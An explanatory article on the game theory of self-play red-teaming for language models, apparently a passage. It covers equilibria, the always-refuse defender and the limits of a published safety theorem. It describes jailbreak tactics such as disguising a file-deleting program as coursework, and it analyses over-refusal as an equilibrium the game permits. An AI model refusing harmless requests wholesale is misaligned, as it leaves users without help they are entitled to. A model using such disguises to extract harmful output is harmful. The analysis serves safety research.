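# Zero-sum self-play red-teaming: its Nash equilibria and the always-refuse defender

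## The attacker-defender game and its rules

Self-play red-teaming is a method for making language models safer. Two models, or two roles of one model, train against each other. An attacker writes prompts to draw out harmful answers, and a defender responds to them. A separate model, the judge, scores each exchange, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Researchers use the mathematics of two-player games to work out what a fully trained defender would look like.

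### Red-teaming and training by score

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before somebody else does. The testers, usually human, look for as many ways as possible to break or hijack the system so that developers can patch the weak spots before release (MIT Technology Review, *Meet GPT-Red*, 2026). Their findings can also inform new safety measurements (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2024).

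In a language model, the fault is often a jailbreak. Developers train chatbots to refuse to answer certain questions, such as how to modify a virus to spread more easily. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the harmful answer anyway. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) mentions rewording, fictional role-play and indirection as jailbreak methods.

Red-teaming by people is slow and expensive, so researchers now use language models for much of the attacking and often train them by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to write the right output in advance. In red-teaming, the score comes from the judge, a model that labels prompts and responses as harmful or harmless, and also labels whether each response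 is a refusal.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave an early demonstration. The target was a chatbot that ran on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and a smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. When the attacker was an ordinary language model with a one-line prompt, its questions drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. Training the attacker with reinforcement learning raised this rate above 40%. But 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible", because it had found that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked, and it mostly repeated that question.

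Perez and colleagues also warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. In the game, a response counts as "safe" when the judge labels it safe, so any errors in the judge's labels also affect claims about the defender.

The trouble with "invisible" is typical of an attacker whose target never changes. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the same failure in an attacker that learned against a fixed defender, where 54.7% of the prompts were about stealing and another 23.1% about killing. Similarly, a defender that practises only against a fixed list of attacks can learn the list and remain vulnerable to other attacks.

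Board-game programs can improve by playing against copies of themselves. Self-play red-teaming similarly trains the attacker and defender at the same time, so the attacker no longer has a fixed target. A successful attack also trains the defender to resist it, and the attacker then has to find a new one. Often a single model plays both roles, with a different instruction for each. There is some evidence that training against a changing defender helps. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that self-play produced attacks 17.8% more diverse, on a measure of semantic similarity, than training an attacker against a static defender.

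### Five terms from game theory

Rock-paper-scissors, at a stake of one pound a round, is enough to illustrate the vocabulary.

A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each action a player could take. Game theorists usually call this a "strategy." For example, "rock half the time, paper half the time" is a policy. A language model is also a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of the text it receives.

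A *best response* is a policy that does as well as possible against a particular opponent policy. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best response is to always play paper.

In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain always equals the other's loss, so no outcome leaves both better off.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose at random, with equal probability for each hand.

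The *value* of a zero-sum game is the average reward that one player can guarantee and the other can prevent them from exceeding. The value of rock-paper-scissors is zero because either player can break even on average, whatever the other does, by choosing randomly among the three moves with equal probability.

An equilibrium is defined for a pair of policies, not a single policy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock against an opponent who mixes the three moves equally earns zero on average. No other policy would do better, so always playing rock is a best response. The pair is still not an equilibrium, because the opponent could switch to paper and win every round. Whether a crude policy can be part of an equilibrium therefore depends on whether the opponent can exploit it.

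In practice, training rarely reaches such a pair exactly, so Ma and colleagues aim for an approximate equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy.

### The rules and the payoffs

Liu and colleagues described the red-teaming game, under the name Self-RedTeam, in a paper first released in June 2025. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) restate the game in *The Attacker in the Mirror* and spell out every payoff condition, so their version is easier to work with.

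The attacker moves first and sends a prompt $x$, which it samples from its policy $\pi_A$. The defender reads $x$ and gives a response $y$, which it samples from its own policy $\pi_D(\cdot \mid x)$. The judge then assigns the pair a reward $r(x, y)$ between −1 and 1. The defender receives $r(x, y)$ and the attacker receives $-r(x, y)$. The reward obeys these conditions:

- If the response is unsafe, $r(x, y) = -1$.
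- If the response is safe, $r(x, y) \geq 0$.
- A refusal is always available, and it earns exactly 0 on every prompt.

The last condition becomes important later. Liu and colleagues treat a bare refusal as safe but low in quality, and argue that this fits the reward models commonly used for safety training, which rate both helpfulness and harmfulness. Any reward above zero is then a bonus for being useful.

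The defender's payoff is never between −1 and 0, so a response that barely counts as harmful receives the same penalty as a catastrophic one. Helpfulness cannot offset that penalty within a single exchange. In Ma and colleagues' game, a neutral reply also scores 0, but the penalty grows with the reply's toxicity.

Unlike a player in rock-paper-scissors, the defender sees its opponent's move before making its own. Its policy must therefore specify a reply, or a probability distribution over replies, for every possible prompt, including prompts that this particular attacker never sends. The attacker's policy is only a distribution over prompts.

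Both players care about the average reward over many exchanges. Write it as $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$:

$$V(\pi_A, \pi_D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

The objective of the game is then

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; V(\pi_A, \pi_D).$$

$V$ is the defender's average score when the attacker's policy supplies the prompts and the defender's policy supplies the responses. The inner "max" is the highest average score that any defender policy can get against a given attacker. The outer "min" is the lowest value to which any attacker policy can reduce that maximum.

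A Nash equilibrium of this game is a pair $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ for which

$$V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D) \;\leq\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\leq\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D^*)$$

for every alternative $\pi_D$ and every alternative $\pi_A$. On the left, no other defender policy scores higher against this attacker. On the right, no other attacker policy pushes this defender's score lower. The number in the middle is the value of the game.

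### A round with a harmful prompt and a round with a harmless one

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a seed prompt that may be harmful or harmless. It should turn a harmful seed into a stealthier request with the same intent, and a harmless seed into one that looks suspicious but remains harmless. Each player may reason in text before it writes, but the other player sees only the finished prompt or response.

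Liu and colleagues give a pair of seeds that differ by only a few words. The harmful one asks for a program that deletes government files. Suppose the attacker disguises this request as an exercise for a course in system administration. If the defender writes the program, the judge labels the response unsafe, and the defender gets −1 while the attacker gets +1. If the defender refuses, both get 0. Suppose also that no response to this prompt would score higher for the defender than refusing. La Malfa and colleagues call such prompts malicious and collect them in a set $M$.

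The harmless seed asks for a program that reads *public* government files. The attacker might reword this as "getting into" government records, while still asking only for files anyone may read. A defender that recognizes the request as harmless and writes a good program might earn the maximum reward of 1, which gives the attacker −1. A clumsy but safe answer might earn the defender 0.2. If the defender refuses, both get 0.

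| Prompt | Response | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Writes the program | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Writes a good program | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

Refusing earns the defender 0 on both harmful and harmless prompts. On a harmful prompt, 0 is the best available score. On a harmless prompt, the defender could have earned 1 point, and refusing leaves a user's legitimate request unanswered. This mistake is usually called over-refusal. The abstract game doesn't deduct points for it, so the defender only misses the reward it could have earned, and only if the attacker sends harmless prompts.

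A small calculation makes the point. Imagine a defender that always answers the harmless prompt well, and refuses the harmful one nine times out of ten. If the attacker sends each prompt half the time, the defender's average is

$$0.5 \times (0.1 \times -1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.45.$$

If the attacker sends only the harmful prompt, the helpful defender's average score drops to −0.1. A defender that refuses everything would score 0 in both cases, which is much worse than the helpful defender's score against a mixed attacker but better than its score against an attacker that sends only harmful prompts. An attacker that maximises its own reward should prefer the harmful prompt against this helpful defender, since harmless prompts only give the defender points.

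Liu and colleagues include harmless seeds so that a defender cannot succeed by refusing every prompt, and the reward in their training runs penalises refusals of harmless prompts. Their theorem and most of the equilibrium analysis apply to the abstract game, which includes neither of these measures.

### How the research got here

In 2022, Perez and colleagues trained only the attacker. The following year, Ma and colleagues trained both sides in dialogues of several rounds, which they called the Red Teaming Game. They kept a growing population of attackers and defenders and were, to their knowledge, the first to approach the problem through game theory. In Self-RedTeam, released in June 2025 and presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Liu and colleagues replaced the populations with one model that plays both roles and learns continuously from its own games. They also added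 a theorem that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives safe responses. In May 2026, La Malfa and colleagues studied which equilibria the game has and reported that one of them includes a defender that refuses everything. In July 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-Red, an attacker trained against a diverse population of defenders with about as much compute as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Wallace and colleagues, who built it, count the Red Teaming Game and Self-RedTeam among their closest predecessors, although they concentrate on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or file. In the self-play runs, they rewarded defenders for finishing their tasks as well as for resisting attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

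That extra reward addresses a problem that OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (2026) acknowledges: a model can look safer simply because it refuses more or can do less. A low attack success rate does not distinguish such a model from one that handles dangerous requests well and ordinary requests normally. The abstract game does, but only on prompts the attacker chooses to send, and the attacker earns nothing by sending prompts that the defender can answer safely and well.

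## Finding every equilibrium of the game

The game with two prompts is small enough to solve by hand, and the always-refuse defender appears in it. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of prompts.

### Two prompts and four plans

Let H be the disguised request for a program that deletes government files, and B the harmless request for a program that reads public files. For simplicity, suppose the defender can only refuse or answer, and its answer to B is always good enough to earn 1.

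The defender chooses whether to refuse (R) or comply (C) for each of the two prompts, so it has four possible plans. In the labels below, the first letter is the reply to H and the second is the reply to B. The numbers are the defender's rewards.

| Defender's plan | Attacker asks H | Attacker asks B |
|---|---|---|
| RR: refuse both | 0 | 0 |
| RC: refuse H, answer B | 0 | 1 |
| CR: answer H, refuse B | −1 | 0 |
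| CC: answer both | −1 | 1 |

The value of this game is 0. Every number in the H column is 0 or less, so an attacker that asks only H keeps the defender from earning more than 0. A defender that plays RR earns 0 on both prompts, so no attacker can make it earn less.

At equilibrium, the attacker always asks H. Suppose instead that it asks B with probability $q > 0$. The defender could then earn an average of $q$ per exchange by playing RC, which gets 1 when the attacker asks B and 0 otherwise. A defender at equilibrium does as well as it can against the attacker, so it must earn at least $q$. But the attacker could then do better by asking only H, which holds any defender to 0 or less, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

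Against an attacker that asks only H, RR and RC both earn 0, while CR and CC both earn −1. The defender therefore never plays CR or CC, but it can mix RR and RC in any proportion. Suppose it plays RC with probability $c$ and RR otherwise. Switching from H to B would change the attacker's average reward from 0 to $-c$. The attacker can't gain by switching, so these strategies form an equilibrium for every $c$ from 0 to 1.

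The defender's benign compliance, $c$, is how often it answers the harmless prompt. The attack success rate is 0 in all of these equilibria, but $c$ can be anything from 0, where the defender never answers that prompt, to 1, where it always does.

RC scores the same as RR on H and better on B, so any developer would prefer it. In game theory terms, RC *weakly dominates* RR. A Nash equilibrium can still include a weakly dominated plan, because a plan only has to be best against the policy the opponent actually uses, and this opponent never asks B. Subgame perfection, a stricter concept, requires the defender's reply to be best for every possible prompt. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for its own version of the game.

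### Small changes to the rewards do not break the tie

Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* that a zero-sum game has exactly one Nash equilibrium for almost all payoff tables. The exceptions are *degenerate* games, in which some policy that uses $k$ actions has more than $k$ single plans as best responses. The two-prompt game is degenerate because the policy of asking only H uses one action and has two best responses, RR and RC.

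Slightly different rewards would still leave more than one equilibrium, so the rule that every refusal earns exactly 0 isn't the cause. The table's eight entries come from only four separate rewards, and RR and RC give the same reply to H, so no choice of those rewards can separate them in the H column. For example, if the judge paid 0.01 for refusing H and every other reward stayed the same, the defender would have to answer B at least 1% of the time, but any compliance rate from 1% to 100% would still give an equilibrium.

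The tie occurs because the defender moves after the attacker. The defender's plan includes replies to prompts the attacker never sends, and those replies don't affect the defender's reward.

### Swapping policies between equilibria

The two-prompt game has infinitely many equilibria but only one value, as does any zero-sum game with more than one equilibrium. The equilibrium policies are also *interchangeable*, meaning that an attacker from one equilibrium and a defender from another form an equilibrium too. Brandl and Brandt credit the result for finite games to John von Neumann, who published it in 1928, about two decades before John Nash defined equilibrium for games in general.

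The proof uses only the two inequalities that define an equilibrium. Suppose $(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ and $(\pi_A', \pi_D')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$V(\pi_A, \pi_D') \;\leq\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D) \;\leq\; V(\pi_A', \pi_D) \;\leq\; V(\pi_A', \pi_D') \;\leq\; V(\pi_A, \pi_D').$$

From left to right:

- $\pi_D$ is a best response to $\pi_A$, so $\pi_D'$ cannot earn more against the same attacker.
- $\pi_A$ holds $\pi_D$ to the lowest possible reward, so $\pi_A'$ cannot push it lower.
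- $\pi_D'$ is a best response to $\pi_A'$, so $\pi_D$ cannot earn more.
- $\pi_A'$ holds $\pi_D'$ to the lowest possible reward, so $\pi_A$ cannot push it lower.

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all the numbers in it are equal. Both equilibria therefore have the same value, $v$.

The swapped pair $(\pi_A, \pi_D')$ also gives the defender $v$. No defender can get more than $v$ against $\pi_A$, because $\pi_D$ is a best response to $\pi_A$ and gets exactly $v$. No attacker can give $\pi_D'$ less than $v$, because $\pi_A'$ is a best response to $\pi_D'$ and gives it exactly $v$. Neither player can gain by switching, so the swapped pair is also an equilibrium.

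Unlike in zero-sum games, equilibria in games with shared interests can have different payoffs. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, two players each choose between two actions. They earn 2 each if both choose the first action, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing the first action and both choosing the second are equilibria, but if one player follows the first equilibrium and the other follows the second, both earn nothing.

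In red-teaming, interchangeability means that every equilibrium attacker is at equilibrium with every equilibrium defender. We can therefore call a defender an "equilibrium defender" without saying which attacker it faces. If always refusing is an equilibrium strategy for the defender, it's a best response to every equilibrium attacker, so a developer can't eliminate it by finding a cleverer equilibrium attacker.

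*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states von Neumann's minimax theorem as an equality between the highest average reward that the maximising player can guarantee and the lowest to which the minimising player can hold it. So a defender that plays optimally loses nothing by committing to its policy first, even if the attacker can study it. Somebody who probes a released model is in roughly that attacker's position.

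### The full set of equilibria

Now let the attacker choose from any finite set of prompts and the defender from any finite set of responses. Language models fit this description if the length of their prompts and responses is limited. Liu and colleagues, for example, capped the model's input and output at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) each.

The limit matters because a game with infinitely many prompts might have no equilibrium. Suppose the defender's best available score is 1/2 on the first prompt, 1/3 on the next, then 1/4, and so on. The attacker could always do better by choosing a later prompt, so this game has no equilibrium.

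Two quantities are enough to describe the equilibria. The first is the highest reward that any response to a prompt $x$ can earn:

$$\text{best}(x) = \max_y r(x, y).$$

The other is the average reward that a particular defender earns on $x$:

$$\text{score}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

A defender's score on a prompt can never exceed the best score available. The defender can always refuse, so $\text{best}(x)$ is never below 0. It equals 0 for the malicious prompts, which make up the set $M$, and is above 0 for all others. The defender's overall reward is its score on each prompt, weighted by how often the attacker asks it:

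$$V(\pi_A, \pi_D) = \sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\text{score}(x).$$

If $M$ contains at least one prompt, the value of the game is 0. An attacker that sends only prompts in $M$ limits the defender to at most 0, and a defender that always refuses gets 0 against any attacker.

**An equilibrium attacker asks only prompts in $M$.** Suppose an attacker sometimes asks a prompt outside $M$. The oracle defender, which gives the highest-scoring safe response to every prompt, would earn $\sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\text{best}(x)$ against it. No term is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive. But the game's value is 0, so no defender can earn more than 0 against an equilibrium attacker.

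**An equilibrium defender scores at least 0 on every prompt.** If it scored below 0 on some prompt, an attacker could send that prompt every time and push the defender's reward below the game's value. This holds even for prompts the attacker never sends at equilibrium.

These conditions are also sufficient. If any attacker that stays inside $M$ plays any defender that scores at least 0 everywhere, the defender can't score above 0 on a prompt in $M$, so it scores exactly 0 there and its overall reward is 0. No other defender can earn more against this attacker, and no other attacker can push this defender's reward below 0, so the pair is an equilibrium.

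A made-up example with three prompts shows which defenders qualify. One prompt is malicious, one is a coding question whose best answer earns 1, and one is a medical question whose best answer earns 0.6.

| Defender | Score on malicious prompt | Score on coding question | Score on medical question | At equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Answers only coding questions | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
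| Gives poor answers | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Oracle | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| As helpful as the oracle, but complies with 1 in 20 malicious requests | −0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | No |

The last defender would be far more useful to ordinary users than the defender that refuses everything, but an attacker that sends only the malicious prompt can limit its score to −0.05. Under the condition, an equilibrium defender never gives a harmful response to a prompt in $M$, because it loses 1 point for doing so and no other response to the same prompt can earn anything to offset the loss.

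Outside $M$, the condition lets a defender comply with each harmless prompt at any rate from 0 to 1, independently of the others. A defender could answer questions in English and refuse the same questions in Welsh. Because the condition applies to the average score on each prompt, a defender can also offset an occasional harmful response outside $M$ with good responses to the same prompt.

The value does not depend on the number of malicious prompts. If the attacker can choose from a million harmless prompts and one malicious prompt, the value is 0, and an equilibrium attacker sends the malicious prompt every time.

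Whether a prompt is in $M$ depends on the judge's scores, not on the asker's intent. If the judge wrongly gives 0 to every safe answer to a harmless chemistry question, that question is in $M$, and the defender gains nothing by answering it even when somebody asks it. A dangerous request can also fall outside $M$. If somebody asks how to hurt themselves, for example, the judge might score a supportive reply above a bare refusal.

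### The always-refuse and oracle bounds

La Malfa and colleagues prove that two particular defenders belong to this family. They call the always-refuse equilibrium a "lower bound" and the oracle equilibrium an "upper bound."

Half of the always-refuse proof is immediate. A defender that refuses everything gets 0 whatever the attacker does, so the attacker has no reason to change. The other half requires an attacker against which no defender can earn more than 0. To get one, La Malfa and colleagues consider only attackers that stay close to a reference policy $\bar\pi_A$, a baseline adversary that concentrates on prompts where no safe response beats a refusal. They measure closeness by total variation distance:

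$$D_{TV}(\pi_A, \bar\pi_A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|\pi_A(x) - \bar\pi_A(x)\big|.$$

The total variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two attacker policies is the share of probability that has to move from some prompts to others to turn one policy into the other. Replacing one attacker with another changes any defender's average reward by at most $2D_{TV}$, because every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the absolute changes in the prompts' probabilities add up to $2D_{TV}$. If an attacker is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the reference policy, the defender's best possible average reward is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than against the reference policy.

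For example, suppose that in the two-prompt game the reference policy always asks H and the actual attacker asks B 5% of the time. The distance between them is 0.05, so the defender's best reward can rise by at most 0.10. It actually rises by 0.05, which is what RC earns. The always-refuse defender still gets 0 and would gain 0.05 by switching to RC, so the pair is an approximate equilibrium in the sense that Ma and colleagues use, but not an exact one.

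To get an exact equilibrium, La Malfa and colleagues also require that the attacker not allow any defender a positive average reward. Always refusing is then a best response, which completes the proof. But this condition is equivalent to asking only prompts in $M$, because the oracle defender earns a positive average reward if the attacker sometimes asks anything else. The reference policy is therefore unnecessary, since any attacker that stays inside $M$ works, however far it is from that policy. Restricting attackers to those near the reference policy doesn't exclude any dangerous ones either, because an always-refuse defender also gets 0 against distant attackers.

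The restriction resembles real training, where developers often start from an existing model and penalise it for moving too far from that starting point. These penalties usually measure distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so La Malfa and colleagues also give a version of their result for KL, with a weaker bound. The defender's reward changes by at most 0.1 if the attacker stays within 0.05 of the reference policy in total variation, or within 0.005 in KL divergence.

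However, the attacker in actual training may not start out as the kind that the proof assumes. In Self-RedTeam, half of the seed prompts are harmless, and Liu and colleagues reward the attacker for keeping them harmless when it rewrites them. An attacker close to that starting point sends many prompts outside $M$, and always refusing is not a best response to it.

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, later proved a similar result without any reference policy. Their game is a multi-turn conversation in which every attacker has a malicious goal. The defender gets −1 if the finished conversation is harmful and 0 otherwise. They assume that a conversation is never harmful if the defender refuses at every turn. The always-refuse defender therefore gets 0, the defender's highest possible payoff, against every attacker. All attackers do equally badly against it,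 so always refusing forms an equilibrium with any attacker.

The single-turn game behaves the same way if the judge checks only for harm and gives 0 to every safe response. All prompts then belong to $M$, and every attacker is an equilibrium attacker. The equilibrium defenders are those that never give a harmful response, whether or not they ever give a useful one.

The proof for the oracle defender is simpler. The defender sees each prompt before it replies, so it can choose the best response to each prompt separately. Mixing several responses can't improve on always giving the best one, because the average of several numbers is never higher than the largest of them. The highest reward that any defender can get against a given attacker is therefore

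$$\max_{\pi_D} V(\pi_A, \pi_D) = \sum_x \pi_A(x)\,\text{best}(x).$$

The attacker minimizes this by staying inside $M$, where every term is 0. La Malfa and colleagues present the oracle equilibrium as conditional on such a defender existing. In a finite game, one always exists mathematically, because every finite list of responses has at least one with the highest score. It is much less certain that training could produce a language model that behaves this way, since the model would have to see through every disguise and always give the best possible answer.

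### Are the two equilibria really extremes?

All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and when $M$ is not empty, that value is 0. The always-refuse defender and the oracle defender therefore both get 0. They differ only in their replies to prompts outside $M$, which an equilibrium attacker never sends. La Malfa and colleagues call these two equilibria "extremal," meaning that they give the defender its minimum and maximum expected payoff. This can't be right if the payoff is the one received at equilibrium.

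On each prompt $x$, an equilibrium defender's score must lie between 0 and $\text{best}(x)$. The always-refuse defender scores 0 on every prompt, and the oracle scores $\text{best}(x)$.

The difference affects average rewards when someone other than an equilibrium attacker chooses the prompts. Suppose a tester draws prompts from a fixed collection in which prompt $x$ has share $T(x)$. An equilibrium defender's average reward on this test can be anything from 0 to $\sum_x T(x)\,\text{best}(x)$. In the two-prompt game, the always-refuse defender averages 0 and the oracle averages 0.5 on a test split equally between H and B. If 99% of the prompts are B, which is closer to ordinary use, the oracle averages 0.99 and the always-refuse defender still averages 0.

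In terms of the game, a user with a harmless request is an attacker who plays badly. Brandl and Brandt recall an old puzzle about such opponents. An equilibrium policy guarantees the value of the game against anybody, but a player seems to have to give it up to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. This is true in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who notices that the opponent favours rock can do better by playing more paper, but then becomes vulnerable to scissors.

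The red-teaming game involves no such sacrifice. The oracle takes full advantage of every "mistake" by answering harmless prompts well, and it keeps its guarantee against malicious attackers. The always-refuse defender has the same guarantee but wastes all of these opportunities, which safety in this game doesn't require.

La Malfa and colleagues also describe the equilibria as indistinguishable to the learning dynamics. This is accurate once the attacker sends only prompts in $M$. Every exchange then gives a reward of 0, whether the defender is an oracle or refuses everything, so neither defender gets any signal to change. Before that point, the attacker may still send harmless prompts, and a defender that answers them gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. The equilibrium that training reaches can therefore depend on what happened earlier in training.

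### When every prompt has a rewarding answer

So far, $M$ has contained at least one prompt. It would be empty if, for example, the attacker could send only harmless prompts and each had a useful answer. The attacker would still try to keep the defender's reward low by looking for the prompt on which even the best response earns little.

For example, a game might have two harmless prompts. One is a hard question about an obscure software fault, and the best possible answer earns the defender 0.2. The other is an easy question with a perfect answer that earns 1. An attacker that asks only the hard question can hold the defender to at most 0.2, and an oracle defender can guarantee at least 0.2, so the value of the game is 0.2.

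The always-refuse defender is no longer at equilibrium. It gets 0, and it could get 0.2 by answering the hard question.

The rest of the earlier argument still applies, with the value $v$ in place of 0 and the prompts with the lowest best score in place of $M$. An equilibrium attacker asks only those prompts. An equilibrium defender scores at least $v$ on every prompt. In this example, the defender must always give the best answer to the hard question, because nothing less earns 0.2. On the easy question, though, it also needs to earn only 0.2. It could give a perfect answer one time in five and refuse otherwise:

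$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.2.$$

The defender could also give a clumsy answer worth 0.2 every time. If it answered the easy question perfectly only one time in ten, the attacker would switch to that question and the defender would average only 0.1. So the attacker forces the defender to be somewhat helpful, but only up to the level that the hardest prompt allows. People with easy questions could still be refused 80% of the time.

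The requirement gets weaker as the attacker gains access to harder prompts. If the attacker can also send a third prompt on which the best response earns 0.05, the value falls to 0.05, and the defender can refuse the easy question 95% of the time. If the attacker can send even a single malicious prompt, the value falls to 0, and the defender can refuse the easy question every time.

$M$ could also be empty in a game with harmful prompts, if the judge rewards a well-explained refusal. Suppose that in the original two-prompt game, a polite explanation of why the defender won't help scores 0.1 on H, while a bare refusal still scores 0. The value of the game is now 0.1, so a defender that gives only bare refusals is not at equilibrium. If the same explanation also scores 0.1 on B, a defender that always sends it scores 0.1 on both prompts, which is enough for an equilibrium even though the defender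 never answers a harmless request. If the explanation is rewarded only on H, the defender has to answer B at least one time in ten to be at equilibrium.

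## What the safety guarantee proves

The theoretical case for Self-RedTeam rests on one theorem. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to any prompt scores at least 0. Every unsafe response scores −1, so they conclude that the response is safe. The summary of *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety* (Jaques, 2025), a talk by a co-author, likewise mentions "theoretical guarantees to handle any adversarial prompt safely." The theorem is correct, but it guarantees less than that phrase suggests.

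### The proof of Theorem 1

Take any equilibrium $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ and let $v$ be the defender's average reward.

The defender's average reward at equilibrium, $v$, is at least 0. The defender could earn 0 by refusing every prompt, and at equilibrium it can't gain by switching to that strategy.

**No prompt scores below the average.** At equilibrium, the attacker can't gain by switching to a single prompt $x$ every time, so $\text{score}(x) \geq v$, where $v$ is the average score.

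Together, these give

$$\text{score}(x) \;\geq\; v \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x.$$

Liu and colleagues use the same two steps in a proof by contradiction, which starts from a prompt that draws a response worth −1.

The proof uses refusal only as a fallback and doesn't depend on whether the defender's answers are useful, so a defender that always refuses also satisfies the theorem. The guaranteed minimum score is the score for a refusal, so if a refusal earned −0.2, the same steps would prove only that $\text{score}(x) \geq -0.2$.

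### What the theorem assumes

The safety guarantee applies only if the players are at an exact equilibrium. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues explain that the theorem describes a property of equilibria and does not guarantee that training reaches one. They also accept that an exact equilibrium is hard to achieve in practice.

The theorem covers a purely zero-sum reward, but training also rewards both players for correct formatting and the attacker for preserving the intent of its seed prompt. In the same appendix, Liu and colleagues treat these extra rewards as limits on which policies the players may use. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. They write that the guarantee applies "verbatim" to this constrained game.

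The first step of the proof uses a fallback defender that refuses everything, which the rules forbid. The step still works if the fallback instead refuses harmful prompts and gives some safe answer to each harmless one, because that defender never scores below 0 either. The second step needs an attacker that can send the same prompt every time, and the rules may forbid that too. Liu and colleagues therefore claim safety only against attackers that the rules allow.

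Even without such rules, the guarantee covers only prompts that the attacker could send. In practice, a trained attacker is a particular language model that tends to write certain kinds of prompts. Liu and colleagues report that the defender's rate of harmless responses stabilised near 100% during training. They then tested their trained version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes. The jailbreaks still drew harmful responses 37.2% of the time, down from 74.2% before training. The defender had learned to resist its own attacker, which had not found many of the prompts that work.

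The guarantee is only as accurate as the judge's labels. If the judge mislabels a harmful response and gives it 0, the defender loses nothing by giving that response every time. The attacker gains nothing from the response either, so the attacker has no reason to look for prompts that produce it, and neither player corrects the mistake.

### A safe average can hide unsafe responses

If a defender always gives the same response to a prompt, its average score on the prompt is the score of that response, so the theorem rules out unsafe responses. But language models usually generate responses with some randomness, as Self-RedTeam's defender does during training.

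Suppose someone asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A clear warning earns 1, and instructions for making a toxic gas earn −1. A defender that gives the warning 60% of the time and the instructions 40% of the time averages

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-1) = 0.2.$$

This satisfies the theorem. The defender can be at equilibrium if it also scores at least 0 on every other prompt and the attacker has a malicious prompt to send instead. A real user who asked five times would have a 92% chance of getting the dangerous instructions at least once.

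More generally, if safe responses to a prompt earn $s$ and a share $p$ of responses are unsafe, the theorem requires

$$(1-p)s - p \geq 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \leq \frac{s}{1+s}.$$

On a malicious prompt, $s$ is at most 0, so no response can be unsafe. When $s = 0.25$, up to a fifth of responses can be unsafe, and when $s = 1$, up to half can be. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the prompts where a good answer is worth most.

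Standard tests may not detect this. Liu and colleagues evaluate safety at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. If the warning and the instructions began with different tokens, the defender in the example would give the warning every time and pass.

### Near an equilibrium

Now suppose that training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, where each player could still gain up to $\varepsilon$. Refusing everything would raise the defender's reward by at most $\varepsilon$, so $v \geq -\varepsilon$. Sending only prompt $x$ would lower it by at most $\varepsilon$, so

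$$\text{score}(x) \;\geq\; v - \varepsilon \;\geq\; -2\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the score on a malicious prompt can be as low as −0.1. A defender that otherwise refuses could therefore give unsafe responses 10% of the time.

This can happen with two malicious prompts and an attacker that sends only the first. Suppose the defender complies with the first prompt 5% of the time and with the second 10% of the time, so its average reward is −0.05. The most the defender could gain is 0.05, by refusing everything, and the most the attacker could gain is also 0.05, by switching to the second prompt. A developer relying on this bound would need $\varepsilon$ to be 0.0005 or less to limit unsafe responses on malicious prompts to one in 1,000.

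Checking $\varepsilon$ is difficult because the attacker's best alternative could be any prompt. If a developer trains a new attacker and it gains 0.05, $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.05, but a better attacker might gain much more.

The bound can also show how far a trained model is from equilibrium. If a defender always gives the same unsafe response to some prompt, its score on that prompt is −1. Since the score can't be below $-2\varepsilon$, $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.5. A single successful jailbreak at temperature 0 is enough to show this, if the attacker was allowed to send that prompt. By this measure, the trained Qwen2.5-14B was far from equilibrium in a game with unrestricted attackers.

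### MAGIC requires the best response to every prompt

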